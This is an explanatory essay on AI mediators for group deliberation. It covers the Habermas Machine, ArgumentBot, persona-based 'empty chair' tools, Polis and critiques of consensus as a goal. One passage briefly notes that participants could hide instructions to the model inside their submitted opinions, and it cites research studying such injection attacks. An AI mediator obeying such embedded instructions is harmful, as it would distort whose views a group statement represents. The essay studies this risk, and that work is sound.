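The strongest evidence on fairness comes from embeddings. The researchers took the embeddings of two opposite sentences, such as "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should not be compulsory", and used the difference between them to define a line from one side of the question to the other. They could then place every opinion and group statement along that line.

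If three people sit at 1 on this line and two sit at 0, a statement that weighted everyone equally would land at 0.6. A statement at 0.9 would mostly ignore the two people at 0, and one at 0.5 would give them more weight than their numbers justify.

The first group statements gave minority opinions a weight close to their share of the group, and the statements revised after the critiques gave them more. Data Phoenix reports that the researchers think this probably happened because a statement that weights everyone equally draws more criticism from the people it suits least, and the revision responds to that criticism. This skew is the opposite of the one critics of AI moderators usually fear.

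Measuring along a line between two opposite sentences partly avoids the problem embeddings have with negation, but it shows only how far a statement leans to each side. A statement could score 0.6 because it includes the minority's reasons or because it states the majority's position more softly. Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground is often a new idea that does not lie between the old ones.

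The explainer describes one such session, on compulsory voting. The winning statement mainly opposed it and proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, an idea none of the five participants had raised. Four of them eventually agreed that the government should not fine people for failing to vote. The fifth still disagreed, and had stopped taking part before the others wrote their critiques. One session proves little, but it suggests a weakness in the mechanism. If a minority gains influence through critiques, it loses that benefit when it drops out early.

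### The gaps its designers admit

Some critics reject the system's aim. *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, for example, objects that the system overemphasises agreement. But the designers also list problems that remain even if agreement is the right aim.

The generative model had no special mechanism for producing a varied or representative set of candidate statements. The developers only made sure that it didn't offer exactly the same statement twice. Tessler and colleagues argue that the set as a whole should mirror the balance of opinion in the group, with some drafts leaning toward each side. Otherwise, the vote can be fair and still give the minority no statement it would want to support. Other researchers have measured a narrowing in models' free writing, so the concern is more than theoretical, although here the model is given everyone's opinions.

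The election also depends on predictions, and the reward model may predict some groups' preferences less accurately than others'. The designers suggest showing participants the predicted rankings so they can correct them, and having the system ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain.

The case also depends on participants being honest. A participant might exaggerate their view to pull the statement toward what they really think. People had little reason to do this in the trials, but they would have reason to in a vote on real spending. Someone could also hide instructions to the model inside their opinion. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) examines such attacks using data from a British deliberation experiment and finds that their success varies with the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric.

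#### From five people to a thousand

Governments would mostly want a mediator for large groups, but DeepMind tested its mediator on groups of five or fewer. Modern language models can read thousands of opinions at once, so the amount of text is no longer the main obstacle. The designers worry more that a system rewarded for winning a huge group's endorsement will write short, bland statements. The statements it wrote for the small groups were informative, but five people are far more likely to agree on specifics than a thousand are.

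The result is also hard to check when the group is large. Five participants can see whether a statement reflects what they wrote, but nobody can easily tell whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions contains a claim that no participant made.

Tessler and colleagues propose hierarchical aggregation to avoid both problems. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a common statement for each table, combine these into one statement for every ten tables, and then combine the ten resulting statements into one. This takes 111 small mediations instead of one large one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level to see where their point disappeared.

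Nobody has yet shown that this works with people, and the seating would probably matter a great deal. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents want step-free stops. If the organisers seat everyone at random at tables of ten, about 35 tables will have nobody who wants them, 39 will have one such person, 19 will have two, and only seven will have three or more. If table statements tend to drop a point that just one or two people make, a view held by 100 residents could nearly vanish in the first round, and later rounds couldn't recover it. If the 100 sat together instead, they would fill ten tables and their view would certainly reach the next round. But then residents who disagree about stops wouldn't have to agree on a statement with each other in the first round.

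People's time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that however fast the mediator works, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its answer is to let AI delegates deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people would no longer rank and criticise the statements themselves, which is the check that makes the Habermas Machine's results credible.

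### Statements for divided parties

Gudiño-Rosero's thesis also tests whether a mediator can write for a larger group with known internal divisions. It uses simulated Swiss lawmakers, so its results are better evidence of how models behave than of what politicians would accept.

The study used an AI agent to represent each of 138 lawmakers in six parties, based on their speeches, votes and other records from 2003 to 2023. For each of 12 proposals on which the Swiss voted between 2024 and 2026, a party's agents stated their positions and a mediator model drafted four "bridging statements", meant to express what the party's factions share. The agents said what each draft had missed or distorted, and the mediator revised the drafts over five rounds.

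Gudiño-Rosero defined factions as groups of lawmakers who had voted alike in parliament. A statement covered a faction if that faction's agents rated it at least 3.75 out of 5 on average, and each faction counted equally whatever its size. The same agents rated the party's official press release on the proposal. A win in the table means that the bridging statements covered a larger share of factions than the press release did, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. The middle column shows results from agents built from the legislative records. The last column shows a check in which the ratings came from the lawmakers' own speeches about the proposals.

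| Party | Wins, rated from records | Wins, rated from speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

Overall, the bridging statements won 47 of 62 comparisons on the first measure and 29 of 42 on the second. The statements were at most 200 tokens long, or roughly 150 words, while the agents read the press releases in full.

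The comparison favours the mediator, however, because it received several rounds of feedback from the agents that graded it, while the press offices received none. Parties also write press releases to persuade voters and project unity, and leaving out a faction may serve those aims.

The simulated ratings are also shaky. Gudiño-Rosero compared the agents' ratings of press releases with ratings based on the same lawmakers' speeches. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.25 for the Centre and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. The Centre's result is one of the best in the table, but it is based on some of the least trustworthy ratings. The results for the Social Democrats and the Greens deserve more confidence because they hold on both measures and their two sets of ratings match more closely.

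The thesis also includes an early, simulated test of hierarchical aggregation. In one version, each faction had its own mediator, and another mediator combined the faction statements. This covered more factions than a single mediator did for the Greens and the Centre, but fewer for the other parties tested. The factions were like-minded groups, unlike the mixed tables that Tessler and colleagues propose, so the result doesn't settle whether their proposal would work. Removing the mediator and letting each agent propose a statement did worse in all three parties where Gudiño-Rosero tried it.

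A statement that covers every faction can still hide that they disagree. In 2026 the Swiss voted on a national climate fund worth 0.5% to 1% of GDP a year. In its press release, the Centre rejected the fund because of the cost, the risk of higher taxes and the money already going to climate protection. The bridging statement also rejected it, and added concerns about pressure on cantons and households and too much central control. But it was still written as a single "we", so a voter couldn't tell whether any of the party's lawmakers disagreed. Gudiño-Rosero suggests having the mediator report the points on which representatives disagree, then testing whether the factions still feel covered. Tessler and colleagues likewise say the Habermas Machine could write statements setting out where a group agrees and where it remains divided.

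## The case that AI can bring missing views into a discussion

An AI mediator can only work with the opinions that participants give it, and many opinions are never voiced. Discussions mostly attract people who already care about the subject. Those who suspect they are outnumbered often say little, and like-minded groups tend to end up holding their existing views more firmly. Supporters of a more active AI moderator argue that human discussion is therefore narrow even without AI, and that a model that can identify missing views could broaden it.

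In *Filling the Empty Chair*, Blom (2025) reports that voter turnout in Rotterdam ranges from 60% in wealthy areas to 21% elsewhere. Blom built AI "digital representatives" to speak for residents in policy meetings they would not attend.

### How groups narrow themselves

People who take part in a discussion may still hide what they think. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, describes experiments in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched another in length. They normally got it wrong less than 1% of the time. When everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, the error rate rose to 36.8%. A single dissenter made people much less likely to conform, which suggests that hearing one unpopular view can make others more willing to speak. But Asch's dissenter was a person, and people may give less weight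 to a machine's dissent.

Discussion among like-minded people causes a different problem, group polarisation. Sunstein defines it as the tendency of a group's members to move, after discussion, toward a more extreme point in the direction they already leaned. Psychologists have two main explanations. According to social comparison theory, people shift toward the position that seems dominant, either because they want the group's approval or because they conclude that the group must be right. According to persuasive-arguments theory, they shift because a group that leans one way mostly produces arguments for that side.

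Suppose there are five good arguments for running buses later and five against, and five residents who all lean in favor meet to discuss the idea. Each knows three of the arguments for it, though not the same three, and all of them know the same single objection. By the end of the discussion, everyone has heard all five arguments for later buses but still only one against, so each resident has reason to feel surer. If somebody had raised one of the four missing objections, the balance would have been 5 to 2, which is less lopsided than the 3 to 1 they started with.

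If persuasive-arguments theory is right, an AI moderator could reduce polarisation by supplying a missing objection. But it may achieve little if social comparison is the main cause of polarisation, because few people care whether a machine approves of them.

*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments, with 455 undergraduates, that tested two theories against each other. Each group contained two camps of similar size. Social comparison theory predicts that the camps will move apart, while persuasive-arguments theory predicts that they will move closer, because each side hears arguments it lacked. The camps moved much closer, and although the usual polarisation also appeared, it was small by comparison. They moved least on popular topics, presumably because people had already heard most of the arguments. A moderator that supplies arguments should therefore help most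 on unfamiliar questions.

This is good evidence that arguments matter, but it doesn't rule out other causes. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends arguments as a sufficient explanation against critics who think social comparison also plays a part. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) identify a third cause. They found that people become more extreme partly by repeating their own views, an effect that new arguments may not counteract.

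Organisers can also supply missing arguments without any AI. Sunstein (2000) notes that groups in James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls do not systematically polarise, and credits the briefing materials they receive on each issue. A language model might improve on a briefing booklet by following the conversation and raising points the group has missed.

### A bot that asks about missing arguments

*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test of this idea, two randomised experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether healthcare should use AI. In some groups, an AI facilitator called ArgumentBot posted arguments the group hadn't mentioned.

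The model took its arguments from a prepared list. To make it, the researchers surveyed 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society across Europe, and two of them sorted the answers into 38 arguments, each with a short explanation. Two, five and eight minutes into the discussion, a language model compared the conversation with the list, identified the missing arguments and picked one at random. The bot then asked, for instance, "Have you considered reliability?" and added the prepared explanation, without telling anyone to respond.

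In the first study, the bot appeared either as "Alex", like any other participant, or as "Alex (Moderator)". The second study added two labels that disclosed that it was an AI. The researchers then removed the bot's messages and used GPT-4o to count how many of the listed arguments the people in each group had mentioned.

| Condition | Average arguments per group, study 1 | Average arguments per group, study 2 |
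|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| "Alex" | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| "Alex (Moderator)" | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| "Alex (AI Participant)" | not tested | 16.4 |
| "Alex (AI Moderator)" | not tested | 16.6 |

Groups with a bot labelled as a moderator mentioned about 8% to 13% more arguments than groups without one. When the researchers counted arguments per person, the bot's effect as an ordinary participant disappeared in the second study, but its effect as a moderator remained, with or without the AI label. The moderator title may have given the bot authority, but the chatroom also highlighted the moderator's messages in orange, so people may have noticed them more.

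Groups were randomly assigned to have the bot or not, so the increase is solid evidence that the bot changed what people said. But the bot introduced up to three arguments per discussion, and the groups gained between 0.8 and 2, so the whole increase could consist of people answering the bot. Vuk and colleagues count a reply to the bot's argument as engaging with it, and leave open whether the prompts also led people to come up with their own ideas. In one transcript, the bot raises AI's ability to spot rare symptoms, somebody agrees, and the group moves on to whether nurses will lose their jobs. In another, the bot brings up the difficulty of fitting AI into existing health systems, and nobody takes it up.

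The count also depends on how finely the researchers divided the list. "Diagnosis speed" and "timeliness of diagnosis" are separate entries, so a group could score twice for saying much the same thing. A new argument that wasn't on the list would score nothing. The two researchers who checked a sample of 100 comments agreed with GPT-4o's labels only 80% of the time.

Vuk and colleagues also hoped the bot would make participation more even by encouraging people with minority views to speak. They found no effect, but their measure could hardly have detected one. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average, then compared the average of these ratios with and without the bot. In a complete group, the ratios always average 1. For example, if one person in a group of four writes 37 comments and the others write one each, the ratios are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which average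 1, just as they would if everyone wrote ten. Comparing the spread of the ratios would have been a better test.

Participants' own impressions were mixed. In every condition with the bot, they reported seeing more arguments that were new to them, but they didn't think the discussion had covered a wider range of viewpoints. In the second study, they also felt that people had a less equal chance to contribute, and they rated the discussion as less representative. The representativeness rating combined how well the discussion reflected their own views, how freely they could speak and whether it included the perspectives of marginalised groups. It fell by 0.15 standard deviations across the four versions of the bot (one standard deviation is the typical spread between people's ratings). The first study showed a smaller fall that chance could plausibly explain.

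The bot may have interrupted people who had only ten minutes to talk. Vuk and colleagues also point out that the list contained expert and mainstream ideas but no fringe opinions, so people with unusual views may have felt even less represented. The result fits the two reasons for valuing diversity. Landemore argues that an extra argument can help a group think, no matter who supplies it. Habermas is concerned with whether the people affected can speak and be answered, and a bot that reads from a list does little to help them do so.

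The experiments also can't show whether it helped for the model to follow the conversation, because the control groups received no outside arguments. Posting three arguments chosen in advance, or giving everyone the list before they started, might have worked just as well.

### Speaking for people who are absent

Other systems present missing views as the opinions of a particular kind of person, or persona. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, based its personas on real opinions. The researchers started with a Dutch climate consultation of more than 12,000 people, sorted the responses into clusters, and had a language model write a profile of each cluster. During a discussion, the AI looked for the profile whose perspective was most clearly missing. It then raised objections from that perspective, using evidence from documents the researchers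 had collected.

They compared this with an AI that summarised the discussion, looked for common ground and suggested a compromise. Sixteen master's students, in four groups of four, tried both versions, one while discussing compulsory home energy improvements and the other while discussing offshore wind farms. Each discussion had five rounds of two and a half minutes, and the AI sent a message after each round.

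With the AI that added absent perspectives, most groups ended up with a more moderate average opinion. With the AI that sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned, including one in which three of the four members had opposed the policy from the start. Persuasive-arguments theory would predict this, since a summary of a one-sided discussion repeats one side's arguments. The students also rated the first AI higher for balancing the arguments (an average of 5.17 against 3.98) than for easing the pressure to conform (4.50 against 3.86).

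With only four groups, though, a change of direction in one group would alter the overall result. Xia and colleagues call their findings descriptive and did not formally test whether the changes in opinion could be due to chance. The groups' starting opinions also differed between conditions, and no group talked without an AI. The first AI seems mostly to have stopped people from drifting toward their group's view, since it led no more of them to move against that view than the second AI did. A more moderate opinion also isn't necessarily a better one, because an AI that argues against whatever a group believes will sometimes argue against the truth.

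In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) gave the model more freedom. They tested their tool in a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how to make their campus more sustainable. The students were volunteers who already cared about the subject, and no staff or local residents took part, so the assembly was an obvious place to look for missing views.

The tool transcribed half an hour of small-group discussion. GPT-4o then generated three personas of people whom the university's policies might affect, each with a job, income, political leaning and life story. Common personas included small local business owners and building maintenance staff. The students chose a persona, read its objections and its suggestions of what they had missed, and could have it propose a question for a panel of experts.

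Two groups raised questions about the cost of green policies for small businesses that closely followed the AI's suggestions. One student said a shopkeeper persona did care about climate change but couldn't afford to. Students agreed most strongly that the tool had prompted discussion of missing perspectives (average 6.16) and were less enthusiastic about its questions (5.42).

They left most of those questions out of their final list, and several found them too general. The researchers may have caused this, since they prompted the model to keep questions "relatively general". A more specific prompt might produce better questions.

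Students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them than they had before the assembly. But they had spent the day in other discussions too, and Fulay and Roy had no control group, so the tool may not have caused the increase. The most obvious alternative to the tool is to have people play the same roles. The idea for the tool came from an earlier assembly where students had struggled to play them convincingly, but nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

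### Keeping people who disagree in the same room

A discussion gains little from a wide range of views if people leave as soon as they meet someone who disagrees. In *Bridging the Divide*, Willis (2026) argues that a chatbot could help by letting people rehearse arguments and explore opposing views without the social risk. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) tested a model that helped more directly, by suggesting messages during the discussion.

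The experiments involved 711 people in the United States, in 80 sessions. In each session, people split into chat groups of three or four to discuss a divisive topic, such as immigration, for four rounds of three minutes. After each round they could stay, join another group or start a new one. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages that firmly defended the user's own position. In others, it also considered the rest of the group's views, acknowledging their points and looking for common ground in its suggestions. A third set of sessions had no AI help.

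Huq and colleagues measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a group. The correlation is close to 1 if everyone shares a group with people who agree with them, and around 0 if opinion plays no part in who shares a group. It fell by an average of 0.135 over the four rounds when people received AI suggestions based on the whole group. It stayed about level or rose slightly without AI help, and AI suggestions that only supported the user's position had no clear effect on it.

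Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, so the fall came almost entirely from people choosing different people to talk to. This may explain why looking for common ground seemed to help here but not in the Delft study. The Delft researchers measured opinions in fixed groups, whereas here people could leave, and they may have stayed because the tone was friendlier. Friendlier conversations did tend to precede more mixed groups, but the researchers didn't vary friendliness separately, so this explanation is less certain than the main result.

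Simply telling people to acknowledge others and look for common ground did not reduce segregation. That suggests the AI's wording made a difference, but the evidence is weaker because those instructions were tested in a later, separate experiment.

In Huq and colleagues' sessions with group-aware suggestions, the model wrote 37% of the messages, and participants sent nearly all of the suggestions they used unedited. They also wrote fewer messages of their own than people without AI help. Participants may therefore have met more people who disagreed with them but seen less of how those people would have put their views. Huq and colleagues didn't measure this, which would require counting the distinct arguments in the transcripts, as Vuk and colleagues did.

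### Who decides what is missing

A shopkeeper persona generated by a model may not express the views of real shopkeepers. Fulay and Roy cite research showing that models predict the opinions of minority groups less accurately and often caricature them. The tool would therefore be least reliable at representing the people most likely to be missing from a discussion. A later version of *The Empty Chair* reports that participants had the same doubt. Fulay and Roy did not ask any real shopkeepers or maintenance staff whether the personas sounded right.

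Imitating a missing view badly could be worse than leaving it out. If an AI persona argues poorly, listeners may think less of the view it represents. Organisers might also stop recruiting the people it imitates, and one student warned that the tool could stifle diverse voices by becoming "a poor substitute" for them.

That student suggested that the AI should just list missing points and drop the invented people. ArgumentBot does this, so it doesn't pretend that a particular person is speaking. But other students said the life stories made the concerns feel real, so dropping them might make the tool less persuasive as well as more honest. Personas based on survey responses, like those the Delft researchers used, are more likely to reflect what people think. They still can't capture views that the survey missed, and a cluster's profile may hide disagreements within it.

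Whoever writes the list of missing views also decides how wide the discussion can become. ArgumentBot's list has 17 arguments in favour of AI in healthcare and 21 that raise a problem or a risk. If a group has said nothing yet, a random choice from the list will produce an objection 55% of the time. The random choice adds no bias, but it reproduces the balance that the researchers happened to find in the experts' answers. In *The Empty Chair*, the researchers decided that the prompt should require at least one persona with little interest in sustainability, which was sensible for a room full of enthusiasts.

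Long before language models, Sunstein noted that a good discussion needs a suitable mix of reasonable views, but that it is hard to say which mix is suitable without already having some opinion on the question. For example, a moderator deciding whether a discussion of vaccines should include someone who thinks they are a plot must either lend that claim some credibility or deliberately narrow the discussion.

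The need to choose which views to include is a reason to let people see and challenge the list. It is not a reason to prefer human organisers to an AI, because they make the same choice when they write briefing materials or invite speakers. Checking the list is easy with ArgumentBot, since Vuk and colleagues published all 38 arguments and anyone can point to one they left out. It is much harder when a model generates the missing views during the discussion, because there is no fixed list to check for omissions.

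## The case against making agreement the goal

Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal for an AI mediator. They would object even to one that predicted everyone's preferences perfectly and never left out a view. A critique in Communications of the ACM accepts the statistics behind the Habermas Machine but calls the underlying view of deliberation overly simple. On this view, a group can deliberate well and still end up divided, or endorse a common statement after hardly deliberating at all.

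### Who does the agreeing

Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and how the generator affects people's autonomy. Zaghouani summarises the argument as saying that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as communicative autonomy, which roughly means people working out together, through their own reasons, what they can accept.

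One version of this argument is that an agreement carries moral weight because the people it binds reached it by giving each other reasons. A system that searches for the wording most people will endorse replaces much of that exchange, so their endorsement carries less weight than an agreement they had reached themselves, even if the wording is identical.

The second premise is easier to challenge. Committees and human mediators also draft text for other people, and people can have their own reasons for endorsing a sentence they didn't write. Whether they can answer back seems to be what matters. Zaghouani applies Volpe's argument this way, holding that a system violates autonomy when participants can't contest how it represents them. If so, the objection is stronger against a one-way summary of 8,000 consultation answers than against the Habermas Machine, whose participants criticise a draft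 and receive a revised one.

### What Habermas meant by agreement

The designers say they named the machine after Habermas because he expected agreement to emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Nicolás Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that this misunderstands him. For Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to reaching agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose a position. But their discussion doesn't have to end in agreement, and in 2022 Habermas called consensus "unattainable". Any decision and the rules that produced it also stay open to challenge.

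Palomo Hernández concludes that the machine turns an attitude people should bring to a discussion into a result the discussion must produce. This is a fair criticism of the machine's name, but the designers' reading of Habermas has some basis. In discourse ethics, his theory of moral norms, a norm's validity still depends on whether everyone it affects could agree to it. The machine could also be useful even if its designers misread Habermas.

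Palomo Hernández also claims that the design leaves no room for a group to discover that its positions are irreconcilable, which is only partly right. In the 2022 tests of the machine's predecessor, most rounds on divisive questions ended without a statement that everyone at least somewhat accepted, and the researchers reported this. But every election produces a winning statement, even when not everyone accepts it, and the text may not show whether everyone did. An official who sees only the winning statement could easily mistake it for an agreement.

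### Choices that look neutral

The designers judge the machine by its efficiency, fairness and ability to handle large groups. Palomo Hernández argues that these standards, like the choice of data and voting rule, favour a particular idea of what deliberation is for. A small team at a company made those choices without public debate. So the machine isn't neutral, even if participants rate its statements as unbiased.

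The questions in the experiments illustrate the problem. A language model wrote them from a list of examples, one of which asked whether it would be good to "further increase taxes for corporations". "Further" can suggest that those taxes have already risen a lot. The designers then removed questions they thought likely to attract extremist or offensive views, which also narrowed what people could discuss. Palomo Hernández concedes that this process isn't strictly part of the machine, since participants could choose their own questions.

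He also objects that the system takes people's preferences as given and looks for the statement that best satisfies them, when deliberation should help people decide what to prefer. He describes this as adding up predicted agreement, but the Habermas Machine combines rankings, so the description fits its 2022 predecessor better. The objection still applies to both, because participants don't argue with each other in either. But he goes too far in saying that an exchange of arguments can't explain why participants changed their minds, because a group statement can carry one person's reasons to another, even if the machine has reworded them.

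Every way of running a discussion, including a human chair or a show of hands, involves choices like these. The argument is therefore a good reason to let participants choose the question, the goal and the voting rule, but a weaker reason to keep AI out.

### Conflict that ought to last

A more radical objection comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, whom Palomo Hernández cites for the view that conflict is unavoidable and a constitutive part of politics. Applied to AI mediation, the argument runs like this:

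1. Some conflicts set interests or values against each other in such a way that no decision can satisfy everyone.
2. A statement that presents such a decision as common ground hides the fact that somebody lost.
3. People who have lost need to be able to say so in order to contest the decision later.
4. A democracy should therefore keep these conflicts visible, and a mediator that aims for agreement works against this.

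A cap on rents, for example, moves money from landlords to tenants however tactfully a mediator describes it.

The argument is convincing for conflicts of that kind, but many disagreements are different. Tessler and colleagues give the example of how the United States allocates kidneys. In the early 2000s, the criteria included how long patients had waited and how many years of life they stood to gain. Critics objected that the system might treat older people unfairly and that it ignored differences in medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups widely praised it. Kidneys were still scarce, so some patients lost out, but people with different objections could accept the same rule. The process took 20 years, which is why Tessler and colleagues want a faster one.

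Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, extend the objection from single statements to the whole project of using AI to improve citizens' assemblies. They argue that ordinary people gain power mainly through collective organisations such as parties, trade unions and social movements. Assemblies bring people in as individuals, and AI tools address technical problems such as size, speed and translation. Better tools therefore give people little extra power, and they draw attention away from those who already hold power, including the companies that own the tools. Oleart and Palomo Hernández call this depoliticisation.

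The evidence comes from citizens' panels observed in the European Union in 2023. At a panel on virtual worlds, participants received goggles so that they could meet as avatars. The goggles were an obstacle for older and less technical people, and the session took place almost entirely by ordinary video call. The panel's final recommendations were friendly to business. At another panel, on studying and training abroad, organisers used an image generator to create faces for the people the policy was meant to help. Several were women of colour, a group mostly missing from the panels.

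The generated faces illustrate how an invented person can stand in for someone nobody recruited. But these observations don't show that AI made the panels less political, because nobody compared them with similar panels that didn't use it. Oleart and Palomo Hernández themselves think assemblies have this flaw with or without AI. A mediator also doesn't have to bypass collective organisations. A union could use one to find out what its own members have in common before it negotiates with an employer.

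### Consensus as a pattern in votes

Polis, an online platform that Taiwan's government has often used, finds agreement without discussion. Participants post comments of up to 140 characters and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's comments, but they can't reply. The software records these votes as 1, −1 or 0 and groups people who voted alike. It then labels the comments with the most agreement in each group "consensus comments".

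Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, draws on the developers' talks, papers and data to argue that Polis changes what consensus means. People used to reach consensus by talking, whereas the developers treat it as a pattern that already exists in people's opinions and that a computer can find. Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association near Amsterdam, gave up on Polis after one trial because it had reported consensus among statements that he thought had no substantive connection, and also because of concerns about data protection.

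Polis doesn't use language models, but its developers have tested Claude on comments from a 2018 discussion about how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. Claude sorted the comments into topics and summarised them. It then used the summaries to write new comments that were likely to win consensus. One read "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Others were general calls for better planning, infrastructure and access to healthcare.

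The residents' most popular comments were much more pointed. They agreed by 143 votes to 4 that developers who stood to profit had too much say over the city's future, and by 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should not vote on it. Connor warns that comments like Claude's could create "illusions of consensus", in which a group thinks it agrees but has nothing to act on.

These votes also complicate the case against making agreement the goal. Over 95% of the people who took a side supported complaints about developers and officials, so widespread agreement can be specific and political. The new comments were probably vague because Claude wrote them from its own summary, which included the subjects people agreed about, such as traffic, but not what they agreed on.

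The comparison is weak evidence about language models in general. It covers six comments from a 2023 experiment, and the developers couldn't test them on residents. Connor compares them with the ten comments that had the best voting record out of 896, so the residents' comments had been selected by vote and Claude's had not. An election like the Habermas Machine's might have removed Claude's vaguest comments, or it might have favoured them if people tend to approve of statements that commit them to nothing.

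### What the defenders reply

The designers of the Habermas Machine call agreement a prerequisite for acting collectively. *Habermolt*, the proposal to let AI delegates deliberate, likewise contrasts its aim of finding a position a group can act on with Polis, which describes disagreement. This argument has some force, since a council can't both keep a bus route and cut it. But the council can vote and act on the result while 40% of residents still object. People can act together even if they disagree with a decision, as long as they accept how it was made. A common statement may still make a decision easier to carry out, particularly one that depends on people's cooperation.

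Defenders can also reply that a common statement may record dissent. Tessler and colleagues accept that a mediator could describe where a group remains divided, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that developers could prompt the Habermas Machine to highlight disagreement. But a new prompt may not be enough, because the machine would still choose among drafts by predicting which ones people will prefer, and a draft that describes a conflict could rank below one that avoids it.

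Zaghouani's proposed system would deal with this by disqualifying any draft that lacks a minority critique or a "tension" line naming any unresolved conflict of values. In the bus example, the line might be "Residents disagree about whether to spend the money on later buses or step-free stops." An election could then choose the best wording but couldn't remove the conflict. Zaghouani doesn't report a test of the design with participants.

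Finally, participants can reject what the mediator writes. Tessler and colleagues say its statements are intended for the approval of the people involved, and participants in the experiments could criticise the winning statement and say they disagreed with it, but this didn't stop it from winning. Zaghouani would let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them and would require their approval at the end, with a right of veto. A veto protects minorities better than a critique does, but it also lets a few people block a statement that nearly everyone supports.

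### Agreeing on what divides you

The political scientists Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek propose meta-consensus as a goal between full agreement and open conflict. People who reach meta-consensus understand a choice in the same way but may still choose differently.

Suppose a council wants to cancel a late bus and spend the savings on step-free stops. Maya supports the plan and Tom opposes it. After talking, both accept that the stops would let wheelchair users travel alone, and that two night workers would lose their only way home. They also agree that whether to support the plan depends on which of these matters more. Maya and Tom still disagree about the plan, but they agree that this is because they rank the two concerns differently.

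A group can also agree on a policy without sharing an understanding of it. Maya might support the plan because of the stops, while Tom supports it because he expects the savings to lower his taxes. They will probably disagree as soon as the council spends the money. Flechtner argues that measuring agreement alone would miss this difference. A mediator that aimed for meta-consensus would ask Maya and Tom to explain what the choice depends on, and would count the first conversation as a success.

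Meta-consensus doesn't tell the council what to do, so somebody still has to decide. It could also exclude people in a less obvious way, because a group has to settle which considerations are relevant. If a resident thinks the real problem is that the council gave the bus contract to a friend, an account of the choice between night workers and wheelchair users leaves that complaint out. Mouffe's objection to consensus would then apply to meta-consensus too.

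In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) see little reason to expect a middle ground on issues such as abortion, where people may disagree about evidence and expertise as well as values. They also warn against treating movement toward a middle ground as success. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of attitudes to immigration may have reconsidered, but may also just be tired or have deferred to a confident chatbot.

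Their alternative is a prototype called CONSIDER, which presents one user with a serious opposing view. It follows the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be true, may contain part of the truth, or may at least help people understand their own position. None of these benefits requires anyone to agree. But because each person talks to a chatbot alone, the tool can't replace hearing from people who hold the opposing view.

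### Systems that report disagreement

A few systems already treat disagreement as an outcome. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents one for policymakers, in which several AI agents debate a policy. A language model or the user chooses which affected groups to represent and gives each agent a demographic profile and a set of values. The agents then make proposals and object to each other's arguments. Each objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and the system treats unanswered objections as conceded.

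The software maps these arguments and objections to work out which proposals survive. If the agents don't converge, it reports the remaining positions, the reasons behind each and their likely outcomes, judged by several value systems, which can include the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. A policymaker can therefore see that two groups want different things and what each would gain or lose.

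Little is known about how well this works. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe two tests. In one, the system tries to reproduce the outcome of a past policy debate using only web pages from before the debate ended. In the other, the user changes the facts of a past case to see whether the proposals change to match, which helps show whether the model is relying on memorized events. They tried both but give no figures for accuracy or for how many real positions the agents missed.

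Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that the agents keep the biases of their underlying models, and that a voice missing from the initial line-up can't be recovered later. They also warn against treating the results as a public consultation. In Flechtner's pilot, personas made agents start far apart but did not improve their meta-consensus, so a KITA AI report could mostly show disagreements introduced by its prompts. The rule about unanswered objections is also a risk, because an agent that overlooks an objection would appear to accept it.

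*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) uses disagreement among AI agents to decide when software should make a moderation decision by itself. Several agents judge a case, and the system compares their reasoning as well as their verdicts. Depending on how they disagree, it can accept the leading verdict, accept it but keep the different explanations, look for more context, or send the case to a person. When the agents interpret the case differently, it usually looks for more context first. This could stop a majority of agents from settling a disputed case automatically. But agents built on similar models may all make the same mistake, and the system would then detect no disagreement.

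## How to measure a loss of viewpoints

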